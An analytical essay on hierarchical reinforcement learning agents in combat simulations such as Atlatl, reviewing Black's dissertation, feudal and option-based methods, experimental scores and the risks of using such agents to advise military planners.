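# Hierarchical reinforcement learning in combat simulations and the safety of AI advice to military planners

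## What would an AI adviser built on a combat simulation do?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, software agents learn to make high-level decisions that set goals and lower-level decisions that carry them out over many steps. Researchers, most visibly at the US Naval Postgraduate School, apply it to combat simulations, which are computer models in which units move, attack and take losses by fixed rules. The method suits combat because armies already divide command into levels.

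The immediate product is an agent that fights simulated battles, but the ultimate aim, according to the doctoral dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), is AI that will "enhance the quality and accelerate the speed of our decision-making processes" in war. Black wrote the dissertation at the school as a Marine Corps lieutenant colonel. Several steps lie between an agent that wins simulated battles and one that improves a commander's decisions, and most of the safety questions arise in those steps.

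### Wargames, simulations and plans

A wargame is different from a simulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. US joint doctrine, as Black quotes it, defines a wargame as a representation of conflict in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". It can be played on a paper map with dice or on a screen. A combat simulation takes positions, weapons and orders and computes who sees whom, who hits and what is left afterwards. Many wargames use a simulation to do this, but a simulation can also run without people making decisions, and then it is not a wargame by the doctrine's definition.

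Black wants to relax that definition. He argues that, for some purposes, an exercise would still count as a wargame if a capable and adaptive AI took a player's place. This is a bigger change than it seems, because by his own account the unique benefit of wargames is insight into how people may decide in war. An exercise with an AI player instead yields information about the AI and the rules it trained on, which may still be well worth having.

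Military staffs also routinely wargame their own plans. They compare several candidate plans, called courses of action, before the commander chooses one. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a guide to the US procedure, lists seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order. The revision of the 2011 edition of US Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, requires combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, to provide multiple feasible options for decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense.

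According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the staff brings to the wargaming step a drawing and a narrative of each course of action, its estimates, and the commander's evaluation criteria. Officers then play the plan through, with some acting as the enemy. This improves the estimates and produces a list of branches (what to do if events go differently) and sequels (what to do next if the plan works). The Sri Lanka Navy, whose doctrine has nearly the same steps, rates wargaming as the most reliable basis for understanding and improving a plan short of carrying it out. After wargaming, the staff compares the surviving plans against the criteria and each other, and the commander decides.

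Black complains that staffs currently assess mostly their own side's plan and do very little to examine how a thinking adversary would respond. A trained agent might fill this gap.

### How an agent learns to fight

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a paper for a NATO symposium, Black and Darken (2024) describe its standard parts, which a toy example can illustrate.

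Suppose a tank platoon stands on a road facing an enemy-held village. The agent's *observation* is the information it receives, here its position, its strength and the enemies in view. Its possible *actions* are to attack straight up the road or to move into a wood on the flank. The *reward* is a number that the simulation returns after each action. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for taking the village and deducts 2 for each vehicle lost. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Formally, it assigns each action *a* in each state *s* a probability π(s, a). The *value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each turn of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9.

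Now suppose that attacking up the road takes the village at once but loses three vehicles on average. The value of this attack is 10 − 6 = 4. Moving into the wood earns nothing this turn, but attacking from there on the next turn loses only one vehicle, for a reward of 10 − 2 = 8. From the road, the detour is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

The agent begins in ignorance of all this. In Q-learning, one of the oldest RL methods, it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and corrects the entry after each try:

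Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. At first, moving into the wood looks worthless because it brings no immediate reward. As the agent repeatedly attacks from the wood, the entry for that attack climbs towards 8. The entry for moving into the wood then climbs towards 7.2, because that move makes the attack possible. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table.

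The agent's choice depends heavily on the penalty the designer sets for losing a vehicle, even when the enemy and the terrain stay the same. With no penalty, the attack up the road scores 10 and the detour scores 9, so the agent learns to attack. Its preference switches to the detour when the penalty reaches a little under half a point per vehicle.

### From a trained agent to a recommendation

A trained policy outputs a unit's next move, but a commander wants to know which plan to adopt. In his dissertation, Black builds agents but not an adviser, though he regards such agents as the basis for future decision aids.

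The staff first encodes each course of action in the simulation, specifying which units go where, when, and for what purpose. The agent plays the enemy, and a second copy may handle the details of the friendly side. The simulation runs the battle to its end and produces a score, then repeats the battle many times because chance plays a large part. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes Chinese computer wargames in which random numbers enter every attack. The same attack may do nothing or may wipe out a squad, and lost units never come back, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a plan is.

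Running many games reduces the effect of chance on the results. Suppose plan A averages 62 points and plan B 58, and that scores typically vary by 30 points from one game to the next. After 25 games the standard error of each average is 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. After 10,000 games it is 0.3 points and A is clearly ahead. Running this many games is realistic for simple simulations, and Black scored his agents over 100,000 games in some of his experiments. But A is ahead only in the simulation, because running more games doesn't correct errors in the simulation's rules.

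The program can now rank the plans by average score and show the list to a person, who decides. Even if the rules were perfect, the averages would not show how much each plan's results vary. Plan A may win easily in nine games out of ten and lose the whole force in the tenth. A commander with no reserves might sensibly prefer a safer plan with a lower average. Staff procedure allows for this, since the commander sets the criteria before the wargame begins. But a single score already combines those criteria, using weights that the reward's designer chose. So a useful adviser would have to show the spread of outcomes and the typical ways each plan fails, along with the ranking.

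### Practice opponent, plan tester, adviser

Black lists many roles for such agents, including adversary force, teammate, tactical adviser, and generator or analyser of courses of action. For safety, it is more helpful to sort these roles by what goes wrong when the agent performs badly.

As a *practice opponent*, the agent plays against officers in training. Black and Darken expect it to push players to their limits and expose their weaknesses, and trainers could adjust its reward so that it fights, for example, to preserve its forces. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a current example, a Marine Corps tournament that pits humans against AI. The agent's moves affect the quality of the training, but no operation depends on them. A weak agent wastes the players' time, and one with odd habits is worse because players may learn to beat those habits.

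As a *plan tester*, the agent attacks a plan that the staff has written, which affects which flaws the staff finds in time. If the agent defeats the plan, officers can replay the game, look at the move that did the damage, and judge whether a real enemy could make it. They learn much less if the agent fails, because a mediocre opponent also fails to defeat bad plans.

As an *adviser*, the agent recommends or ranks courses of action, and the commander's choice depends on its output. An error in that output ends up in the order unless somebody catches it. Such errors are hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong if the agent ranks the better plan fourth or never generates it.

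The same trained network could serve in all of these roles, but success in one is not equally good evidence of ability in the others. A record of beating human players is good evidence that an agent makes a worthy opponent but weaker evidence that it ranks plans well, since a player can win with one reliable style and judge all the others poorly.

### Why proponents want one

Proponents' first argument is speed. Black argues that commanders face more information and have less time, and that AI could shorten the cycle from observation to decision. This is plausible for playing plans through, which a computer does faster than a staff. It is less obvious for the rest of the work, because somebody must still encode the plans and understand the result well enough to act on it.

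The more interesting argument is that an AI adviser might offer original ideas. Senior officers have been through much the same schools and careers, and Black worries that this makes them think alike. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would not occur to him. An agent that learns from reward rather than from doctrine might find some of those things. Black and Darken point to board games for support. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov observed that chess programs had shown players tactics that humans had missed in centuries of play, and a study by Shin and colleagues found that Go players made better decisions when they had access to an AI's reasoning.

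This is real evidence that machines can teach experts something new. But in chess and Go, the rules of the training game are the rules of the real one. Black concedes that successes in competitive games are hard to carry over to military wargaming because those games have fixed rules and consistent starting positions. Carrying them over to war is presumably harder still. It also seems wrong to call an RL agent "free from such experiential biases", as Black and Darken do, because all of its experience comes from one simulation with one reward. A plan that surprises the staff may be a discovery or may exploit a quirk of the software, and they can't tell which from the surprise alone.

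Both works propose keeping a human in the partnership, as in Kasparov's "centaur" chess, where a person and a program play as a team. In Kasparov's account, the person at first supplied the strategy and the program the tactics, but as the programs improved, the person's job shrank to "quality control". If AI military advisers follow the same path, human checks will become more important as the AI's advice becomes harder to check.

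### The Chinese comparison

Much of Black's urgency comes from China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has little recent experience of combat, and he argues that it has moved faster than the Pentagon to make up for this with computerised wargames and AI. His two main examples are Mozi and AlphaWar. He describes Mozi as a planning and training system for joint operations, with a human in the loop, on which developers can also train agents. He calls AlphaWar an AI-driven wargaming simulation.

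The description of AlphaWar is mistaken, because Yin and colleagues, who work at the institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that built it, present it as an agent that plays wargames. It learned from labelled examples and from games against itself. They report that in 2020 it passed a Turing test in matches with professional-level players, meaning that it played like a human. But Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it trailed the top human strategists in coordinating units and using weapons. Yin and colleagues add that most agents in Chinese contests followed hand-written rules, and that a breakthrough against human players was still some way off. Their assessment is old, since they submitted the paper in 2021.

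Elsa Kania's *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019) reports more impressive results. An agent called Prophet 1.0, from the same institute, beat human teams seven to one in September 2017 and top teams three to one that December. Kania treats the wins as a proof of concept. At the time, the organisers still planned to move beyond simpler land warfare scenarios, and she expected any transfer to a real battlefield to be hard.

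Mozi is harder to assess because Black takes his whole description of it from a single reference. Janes (2021) reports that that year's national wargame competition was named after the philosopher Mozi, but this isn't evidence of what the software can do.

Chinese interest has not faded. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* gave developers a common standard. In Taiwan, 張, in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, recommends that the navy corrupt the data and deceive the algorithms on which such systems rely. So Black is right that China has worked on wargaming agents for years. But contest scores from 2017 and a Turing test from 2020 do little to establish that any of these agents gives good advice.

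The official Chinese position on who decides is close to Black's. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The newspaper consistently presents AI as an assistant that processes information and drafts options while the commander decides and bears responsibility. Articles that explicitly affirm the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while all articles covering AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article, and he treats the results as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, not of what officers privately believe.

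Lim also doubts that the commitment will hold. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim sees the turn to AI partly as an attempt to compensate for commanders whom Xi Jinping does not trust. Some officers already want to go further than the newspaper does. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian in *China Military Science*. Zhu wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Scholars at two military universities, writing in the same journal, are more cautious and want algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

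## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning fail as the battle grows?

An agent must be good at fighting simulated battles before anyone can use it to test or recommend plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single policy chooses every unit's moves based on the whole board, has produced such agents only for small battles. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* (2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, notes that earlier experiments covered only small wargames. Black adds that when researchers tried larger scenarios, their agents usually performed poorly. The simulation the school uses for its experiments shows the reasons most clearly.

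### Atlatl and its scripted opponent

Atlatl is a deliberately simple combat simulation that the school built for AI research. Two sides, blue and red, take turns giving each of their units one action on a board of hexagons. Black uses only infantry, and each infantry unit has seven possible actions. It can pass or pick one of the six neighbouring hexagons, moving there if it is empty and attacking if it holds an enemy. A unit starts with 100 strength points and leaves the game when it drops below 50. The score, always from blue's side, combines damage with control of cities.

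*Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) describes a fuller set of rules for Atlatl, with four types of unit and five types of terrain. Combat involves no dice. The damage from an attack is the attacker's strength multiplied by a firepower factor for the two unit types, a factor for the defender's terrain and a constant of 0.5. Infantry in a city, for example, suffers half the usual damage. The agent sees every enemy unit, so there is no fog of war. An agent that struggles in Atlatl is therefore failing at something easier than most wargames, and easier still than war.

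The agent's observation is a stack of 18 grids, or layers, each the size of the board. One layer marks the unit whose move it is, another marks the units that have yet to move, and a third marks the legal moves. Two layers give the strength of the blue and red units, four give unit types, five give terrain, and two show who owns the cities. The last two give the stage of the game and the score. The observation contains 450 numbers on a 5×5 board and 2,592 on a 12×12 board.

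The usual opponent is a script called Pass-Agg, short for "passive" and "aggressive". It attacks if its side's total strength is at least equal to the other side's, and otherwise defends. In either case, a unit next to an enemy attacks it, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise, an attacking unit moves to the hexagon with the smallest combined distance to the nearest enemy and the nearest city, while a defending unit moves toward the nearest city. The script has no rules for planning ahead or coordinating units.

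### Too many choices to try

In Black's larger scenarios, each side has six or nine units and 20 turns. Nine units make 180 moves over 20 turns, so with seven actions for each move, one side has at most 7^180, or about 10^152, possible sequences of actions. The true number is lower because units die and because board edges and friendly units block some moves. A single turn allows up to 7^9, or about 40 million, combinations of orders. Black's 5×5 boards allow at most five units and ten turns, which limits one side to about 10^42 sequences.

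A learning agent can generalise from one position to similar ones, so it doesn't have to try every sequence of actions. But it has to stumble on good sequences before it can learn from them, and this can take a long time even in a tiny battle. Cannon and Goericke describe how Moy and Shekh trained an agent on an Australian military wargame with one unit on each side. Training took about 24 hours, but only about 15 minutes when the agent could use three hand-written behaviours, such as moving towards the objective. Without them, the agent had evidently spent most of its training learning things that a programmer could have written down.

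### Rewards that come too late

An agent may capture a city on turn 15 because of a move it made on turn 3. To learn that the early move was good, it has to credit that move for the capture, but the discount factor γ shrinks this credit with every step in between.

Black sets the discount factor γ to 0.93, so a reward loses about half its weight every ten moves, and one 40 moves away counts for about 5.5% of its face value (0.93^40). Atlatl treats each unit's move as a separate step, so the same 40 moves cover less of the battle as the army grows. They last about 13 turns with three units and under five with nine. Suppose one of nine units has to cross a 10×10 board to take a city. It needs nine moves, and the last comes 72 steps after the first, so when the unit sets out, the city's points count for about 0.5% of their face value.

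In principle, an agent with perfect estimates would still head for the city if it had no better option, because 0.5% of a reward is more than no reward. But a neural network's estimates contain errors, and an error of one point is enough to hide a difference of half a point.

The discount affects how the agent treats its own losses as well as how fast it learns. Black's training reward counts only increases in the game score, multiplied by the share of the force's original strength that remains. Losing units therefore lowers the agent's reward only by making later gains smaller, and the discount reduces the weight of those later gains. Cannon and Goericke describe a related, earlier finding by Boron, whose agents learned either to mass their forces or to economise on them, depending on the discount factor.

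Raising γ would give distant rewards more weight, but Black would need a value of about 0.984 for a reward 180 moves away to count as much as one 40 moves away does now. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) explains that a low discount factor doesn't suit long tasks with rare rewards, while a high one brings further problems, which researchers usually attribute to errors that build up during learning.

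The errors build up because Q-learning corrects each estimate using its own estimate for the next step, so any error there passes back along the chain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with an artificial combination lock. The agent had to choose the correct one of two actions at each position in a row, and any mistake sent it back to the start. They compared two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network form of Q-learning. One version corrected its estimates using the next step, and the other using the estimate 64 steps ahead. As the lock grew from 256 positions to 4,096, the one-step version's performance fell faster.

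Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would help, giving four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots doing long tasks. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest. A much larger network helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, whereas shortening the chain of decisions improved results substantially. These agents learned from a fixed record of past behaviour, while an Atlatl agent keeps playing new games, so the robot results apply only by analogy. The combination lock is closer to Black's case because he also trains with DQN.

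### Unfamiliar starting positions

A staff would want to use the agent on battles it wasn't trained on. If nine identical units on each side could start anywhere on a board of 100 hexagons, there would be about 10^24 ways to place them. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these, and an agent trained on just a few may memorise them. It might learn to send its lead unit north-east three times because that works from the positions it trained on, without learning why it works.

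In Atlatl, researchers can set how many different starting scenarios an agent trains on. Black reports that agents with the full 18-layer view had worked on boards up to about 5×5 with around five scenarios or fewer. On larger boards, or with more scenarios, they typically did poorly unless researchers added other techniques.

Cannon and Goericke's results fit this pattern. They trained agents in eight simple scenarios, including two units against one and three against two, and report optimal or near-optimal play overall. Some agents started from fixed positions and others from several. In the two-against-two battle, they evaluated the fixed-start agent after 2 million training steps and the varied-start agent after 3 million. They also tested whether an agent could transfer what it had learned on one map to another. Generalisation is therefore possible in Atlatl, at least in very small battles.

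### A view centred on the unit

Black tried to make learning easier by showing the agent its immediate surroundings exactly and the rest of the board only roughly. Black and Darken (2024) published the same experiment as a conference paper, *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*.

Each of the 18 layers becomes a 7×7 grid with the moving unit at its centre, whatever the size of the board. The inner 5×5 cells reproduce the two rings of hexagons around the unit. Each of the 24 border cells covers 15 degrees of direction. To fill a border cell, the program adds up everything farther away in that direction, giving less weight to more distant items, and caps the total at 1.

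As both works print it, the weight w at distance d is:

- w = 1, if d is at most 3
- w = 1 − 0.9 × (d − 3)/(7 − 3), if d is between 3 and 7
- w = 0.1 − 0.9 × (d − 7)/(100 − 7), if d is at least 7 but below 100
- w = 0.01, if d is 100 or more

The third line can't be what they intended. It turns negative just beyond a distance of 17 and approaches −0.8 at 100, although the text describes a gentle decline to a minimum of 0.01. A coefficient of 0.09 instead of 0.9 would produce that decline. It is unclear whether the program contains the same error. A worked example in both versions gives a full-strength unit ten hexagons away a value of 0.7. This looks like a slip for 0.07, the value the printed coefficient yields (the corrected one yields about 0.10). The coefficient error matters little for the results, because no two hexagons on the largest board in the experiment are more than 16 apart,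 so no weight would have turned negative.

The compression loses information even with the right formula. A full-strength enemy four hexagons away appears as 0.775, and one at half strength as about 0.39. But a full-strength enemy between five and six hexagons away also appears as about 0.39, so the agent can't tell a weak unit nearby from a strong one farther off. The compression can also hide how many enemies there are. Two full-strength enemies in the same direction, at distances of four and five, add up to 1.325, which the cap cuts to 1. A third enemy behind them doesn't change that cell's value, even though it could matter to an agent deciding whether to advance.

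### The results from 3×3 to 12×12

Black and Darken compared the two views on square boards from 3×3 to 12×12. Each board had one city and no other special terrain. On a board of length n, each side had 2n turns and between about n/2 and n units, and every game began from a new random position. They trained an agent with each view at each size for 10 million steps against Pass-Agg, then tested each agent in 100,000 games against the same opponent. For comparison, Pass-Agg and a player that moved at random also played blue in the same number of games.

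The dissertation and the conference paper give the same mean scores, rounded here for six of the ten sizes:

| Board | Local view | Full view | Pass-Agg | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5×5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6×6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 7×7 | −154 | −809 | 133 | −865 |
| 9×9 | −491 | −1,039 | 133 | −1,079 |
| 12×12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

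Pass-Agg averages well above zero against a copy of itself, so the blue side must have some built-in advantage, presumably from moving first. A score of zero in this table therefore does not represent an even match. It is fairer to judge each agent by where its score falls between those of random play and the script at the same size.

By this measure, the full view fails once the board grows even slightly. It nearly matches Pass-Agg on the 3×3 board, but it covers only about 19% of the distance from random play to the script at 5×5, and only 4% at 12×12. Black says that the full view had worked at 5×5 with a handful of starting scenarios. Here every game was new, which suggests that variety alone can make an agent fail on a board of 25 hexagons.

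The local view does much better. It clearly beats the Pass-Agg script on boards up to 5×5 but falls behind it at 6×6. On the 12×12 board it loses heavily but still closes about 31% of the gap between random play and the script.

Black and Darken had expected the full view to do at least as well as the local view on the smallest boards, where there is little to simplify. They suggest that the local view helped because it always puts the moving unit in the centre. The 3×3 result strongly supports this. On a board that small, every hexagon lies within the inner 5×5 cells wherever the unit stands, so the local view compresses nothing. It also gives the network more numbers to process, since it always has 882 and the full view of a 3×3 board has 162. But in the local view, an enemy directly to the north always appears in the same cell. In the full view, that enemy appears in a different cell for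 each position of the unit, so the network has to learn how to respond to it many times over.

Chance in the test games can't explain these differences, since the standard errors are all below 4 points. But those errors don't measure luck in training, and a second agent trained the same way might score somewhat differently. The agents also trained against Pass-Agg, the same script they later faced, so they may have beaten it by learning its habits more than sound tactics. On a 5×5 board, the local agent scores 225 against Pass-Agg and the script itself scores only 124, so the conference paper's claim that Pass-Agg regularly achieves near-optimal scores can't be right for that board.

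### Would more training solve it?

Black and Darken attribute the decline in performance on larger boards mainly to the training budget. They expect that with more training, the script would not overtake the agents until the boards were larger. This explanation has some merit. Agents on larger boards faced a harder problem and had fewer complete games to learn from, because larger battles take more moves to play out. If no units were lost, 10 million training steps would cover over half a million games on the 3×3 board but as few as 35,000 on the 12×12 board.

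Reinforcement learning can also work in long games. Cannon and Goericke point to the video game Dota 2, where a match requires over 20,000 decisions, each from thousands of possible actions. OpenAI's system competed successfully against professional players in 2019. Black's question is narrower because he wants methods that work with reasonable amounts of computing.

But the experiment doesn't show whether more training would be enough. Larger boards also had more units and longer games, while the discount stayed at 0.93. The local view simplifies what the agent sees, but the agent still has to make as many moves and wait as long to be rewarded for a distant city. If the delay is the main problem, extra training may help less than hoped, as extra data did for Park and colleagues. A better test would keep the board fixed and vary the number of units, the discount and the training budget separately.

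Based on the scores, Black proposed confining his lowest-level agents to areas of about 5×5 hexagons, where agents using the local view still beat the script. On a larger board, something else then has to decide which area each agent fights in.

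## How does a hierarchy divide a battle into smaller decisions?

In Black's design, a manager is an agent that has no piece on the board and only tells a group of units where to fight. A commander above the managers tells them which part of the board they may use. The units still move one hexagon at a time, but the agents above them choose from a short list of places and decide much less often. Ordinary Q-learning can't train these higher agents without changes, because its rule for updating estimates is designed for decisions that last exactly one step.

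### Decisions that last many steps

The usual remedy is to let the agent choose among *options*, which are courses of action that may last several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option by three parts:

- an initiation set I, which lists the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy π, which picks the individual actions while the option runs
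- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches

(A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the formal model of a task that underlies reinforcement learning.) According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most widely used formalism for actions that last several steps.

For the tank platoon on the road to the village, "attack through the wood" could be an option. The platoon may start it anywhere on the road. The option's policy moves the platoon into the wood and then attacks, and the option ends when the platoon holds the village or has lost half its vehicles. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between ordinary actions and longer options in the same way.

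The Q-learning rule needs only a small change:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Q(s, o) is the estimated value of starting option o in state s, s′ is the state in which the option ended, and k is the number of steps it took. The maximum is over the options o′ that the agent could start in s′, and α and γ keep their earlier meanings. The reward r is now the sum of the rewards the agent collected during the option, each discounted by the time since the option began: r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k. When k is 1, the update is the same as the ordinary rule.

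Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 as before, and every entry in the table starts at zero. On its first trip, the platoon goes through the wood and takes the village for a reward of 8. Ordinary Q-learning raises the entry for the attack to 4 but leaves the entry for moving into the wood at zero, because the attack's entry was still zero when the agent updated it. The entry for moving into the wood rises to 1.8 on the second trip. With the option, r is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the option's entry rises to 3.6 on the first trip. The advantage grows with the length of the option, because the ordinary rule passes a reward back only one step per trip.

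Options also help an agent find rewards. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) lists exploration, planning and credit assignment among their uses. On an open board, a unit that steps to a random neighbouring hexagon every turn is typically only four or five hexagons from its start after 20 turns. A manager that picks areas at random sends its units right across the board.

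*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that once an agent selects an option, it effectively prunes every action that the option's policy wouldn't choose, until the option ends. This makes the search smaller, but the agent can't switch to another option partway through.

### Managers who hide the reward

The update rule does not set the rewards, so the designer of a hierarchy has to decide what to reward at each level. Rewarding every unit with the score of the whole battle would bring back the problem of working out how much one move among hundreds contributed to the result.

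In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) proposed a hierarchy modelled on a feudal estate. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for those below them, and only the lowest level acts on the world. Each level uses Q-learning to earn rewards from the level above.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* relies on a rule called reward hiding, which requires managers to reward subordinates for doing as they were told, whether or not this helped the manager satisfy its own superior. If a manager sends a platoon to the wrong hill and the platoon takes it, the platoon still earns its full reward, and the bad choice lowers only the manager's reward. The platoon can therefore learn how to take hills while the manager is still learning which ones to target.

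Under a companion rule, information hiding, each level sees only as much detail as its task requires. Subordinates don't know what orders their manager received, and the manager's superior doesn't know what orders the manager gave. Black notes that this can be wasteful, because a subordinate that knew the larger goal could sometimes skip a pointless intermediate order. But that subordinate would have to observe as much as an agent solving the whole problem, which the hierarchy is meant to avoid.

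Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze that they divided into blocks and then into smaller blocks, and it explored the maze more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning did. But in Rood's thesis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy*, a feudal agent playing Atlatl fell short of the performance that large wargames need. Black reports that Rood blamed the lowest level, which responded too unpredictably to its manager's goals for the manager to learn from the results.

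### Commander, manager and operator

Black's full design uses a 20×20 board. Each side starts with one to three commanders. Every commander has three managers, and every manager has three operators, which are the infantry units on the board. A side therefore has between 9 and 27 units. Commanders and managers exist only as decision-makers in the program.

A commander gives an order by picking one of the nine cells in a 3×3 grid over the board. The program centres a 10×10 *operating area* on that cell, shifting it if necessary to keep it on the board. Each manager then picks one of nine cells within the operating area, and the program draws a 5×5 *objective area* in which the manager's three operators must fight. The areas are larger than the grid cells, so neighbouring choices overlap, and two managers can pick the same one.

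| Level | What it observes | What it chooses | When it chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The whole board, condensed to a 5×5 grid | One of nine operating areas | After 40 phases |
| Manager | Its operating area, condensed to a 5×5 grid | One of nine objective areas | When all its surviving operators are inside the objective area |
| Operator | The 7×7 local view, with everything outside the objective area set to zero | Pass, or one of six neighbouring hexagons | Every turn |

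A phase is one side's turn. The game lasts 80 phases, and a commander decides only twice, at the start and halfway through.

Each cell in the commander's grid adds up the contents of 16 hexagons, and each cell in the manager's grid adds up four. With 17 layers, the commander and the manager each receive 425 numbers, whereas the full 18-layer view of a 20×20 board would contain 7,200. One layer marks the units under the agent's own control, and another marks the areas that its fellow commanders or managers have chosen. The commander can tell roughly how strong the enemy is in each part of the board, but not exactly where any unit stands.

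Taken literally, Black's description means that a learned operator at the edge of its objective area can't see an enemy in an adjacent hexagon outside that area. His scripted operators don't have this limit, because they check every adjacent hexagon for targets.

Both kinds of area are options, and Black chose in advance when they end. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), the commander was to issue a termination condition with each goal. When a scripted operator meets an enemy on the way to its area, it attacks instead of moving on. Under the simpler, preset rule, its manager must then wait for that unit to win, die or get free before giving its other two units a new order.

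Black tried several rewards for each level, some of which mainly favour capturing cities or destroying enemies. His general-purpose reward for a manager is:

max(R − P, 0) × S/S₀ + B

R is the score the manager's units have accumulated through damage, losses and cities. P is 25 if the manager has chosen the same area as another manager, and zero otherwise. S/S₀ is the share of its units' original strength that remains, and B is 25 at the end of the game and zero before that. If the units earn 60 points and keep 80% of their strength, the manager receives 48 before the end of the game, or 28 if it has chosen the same area as another manager. The commander's version adds up the results of all the units under the commander.

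Because the formula replaces negative results with zero, a manager whose units score −10 gets the same immediate reward as one whose units score −100. The manager can learn to avoid the heavier defeat only if that defeat reduces the points it earns later, so this reward gives it little guidance when the best it can do is lose slowly.

The design takes strict information hiding from the feudal idea, but it doesn't reward any level for obedience. A manager can't disobey its commander because every area on its list lies inside the operating area. The learned operators train on separate 5×5 boards without a manager.

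Each level also has several behaviours to choose from, some scripted and some trained with different rewards. Operators have 11, managers 12 and commanders 7. Black trained a separate network for each behaviour to predict the final score from the current position. At each decision, the program uses the behaviour with the highest predicted score. Black and Darken explain that each prediction assumes blue will keep to the same behaviour for the rest of the game. But the program selects again at the next decision, so blue probably won't play the rest of the game as any of the predictions assumed.

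### How much smaller the problem becomes

The 10^152 possible sequences in the previous section came from nine units moving for 20 turns on a 10×10 board. Black first tried a hierarchy on boards of this kind, where learned managers directed scripted units. Three managers controlled the nine units, and each manager chose from 49 areas rather than nine.

If each of the three managers decides four times in a game, they make 12 decisions in total. With 49 choices per decision, there are 49^12, or about 10^20, possible sequences. The later design has nine choices, which gives 9^12, or about 3 × 10^11. These figures are only an illustration, because a manager makes each new decision when its units arrive, not on a schedule. A manager that picks the area its units already occupy presumably decides again almost at once.

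The units still have to choose their own moves. If each order lasts five turns, a manager's three units make 15 moves per order, which allows up to 7^15, or about 5 × 10^12, sequences. But operators can learn to fight these small battles separately and reuse the skill in every area. The sizes of the separate problems are then added together, not multiplied as they are in an undivided battle.

Black shows the same effect with a robot that must leave a building with four identical rooms. Each room has 25 squares and the robot can move in four directions, so ordinary Q-learning needs a table of 400 entries. A hierarchy needs one routine for leaving a room to the north and another for leaving to the west, each with 100 entries. Eight more entries record which exit to take from each room, for a total of 208. This saving depends on the rooms being alike. Two objective areas on a battlefield may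 differ in their cities, the strength of the enemy and what lies just outside, so operators need much more varied training than the robot.

A hierarchy improves how an agent learns about distant rewards, but it doesn't make those rewards count for more if the agent follows the update rule strictly, because γ^k still discounts them for every elapsed step. With nine units and five turns per order, each order lasts 45 steps. At Black's discount factor of 0.93, a reward three orders away would count for about 0.006% of its full value, the same as without a hierarchy. However, the estimate of that reward passes back through three corrections instead of 135, which gives errors fewer chances to build up.

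A designer can avoid the heavy discount by applying γ once per decision instead of once per step. A reward three orders away then keeps about 80% of its value. Black may have done this. His equations for options discount every step, but his manager's reward adds up points without discounting them, and standard DQN software discounts once per decision unless someone changes it. However, discounting per decision weakens the manager's incentive to choose an order that takes two turns over one that takes ten.

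### Training one level at a time

When all the levels learn together, as a real headquarters and its units do, each level's training changes the environment in which the others learn. An order to take a village might earn 2 points on average while the operators are still poorly trained, and 8 once they have improved. A manager that learned early on to avoid the village is relying on results from before the operators improved. When it changes its orders, the operators in turn face situations for which they have had little practice.

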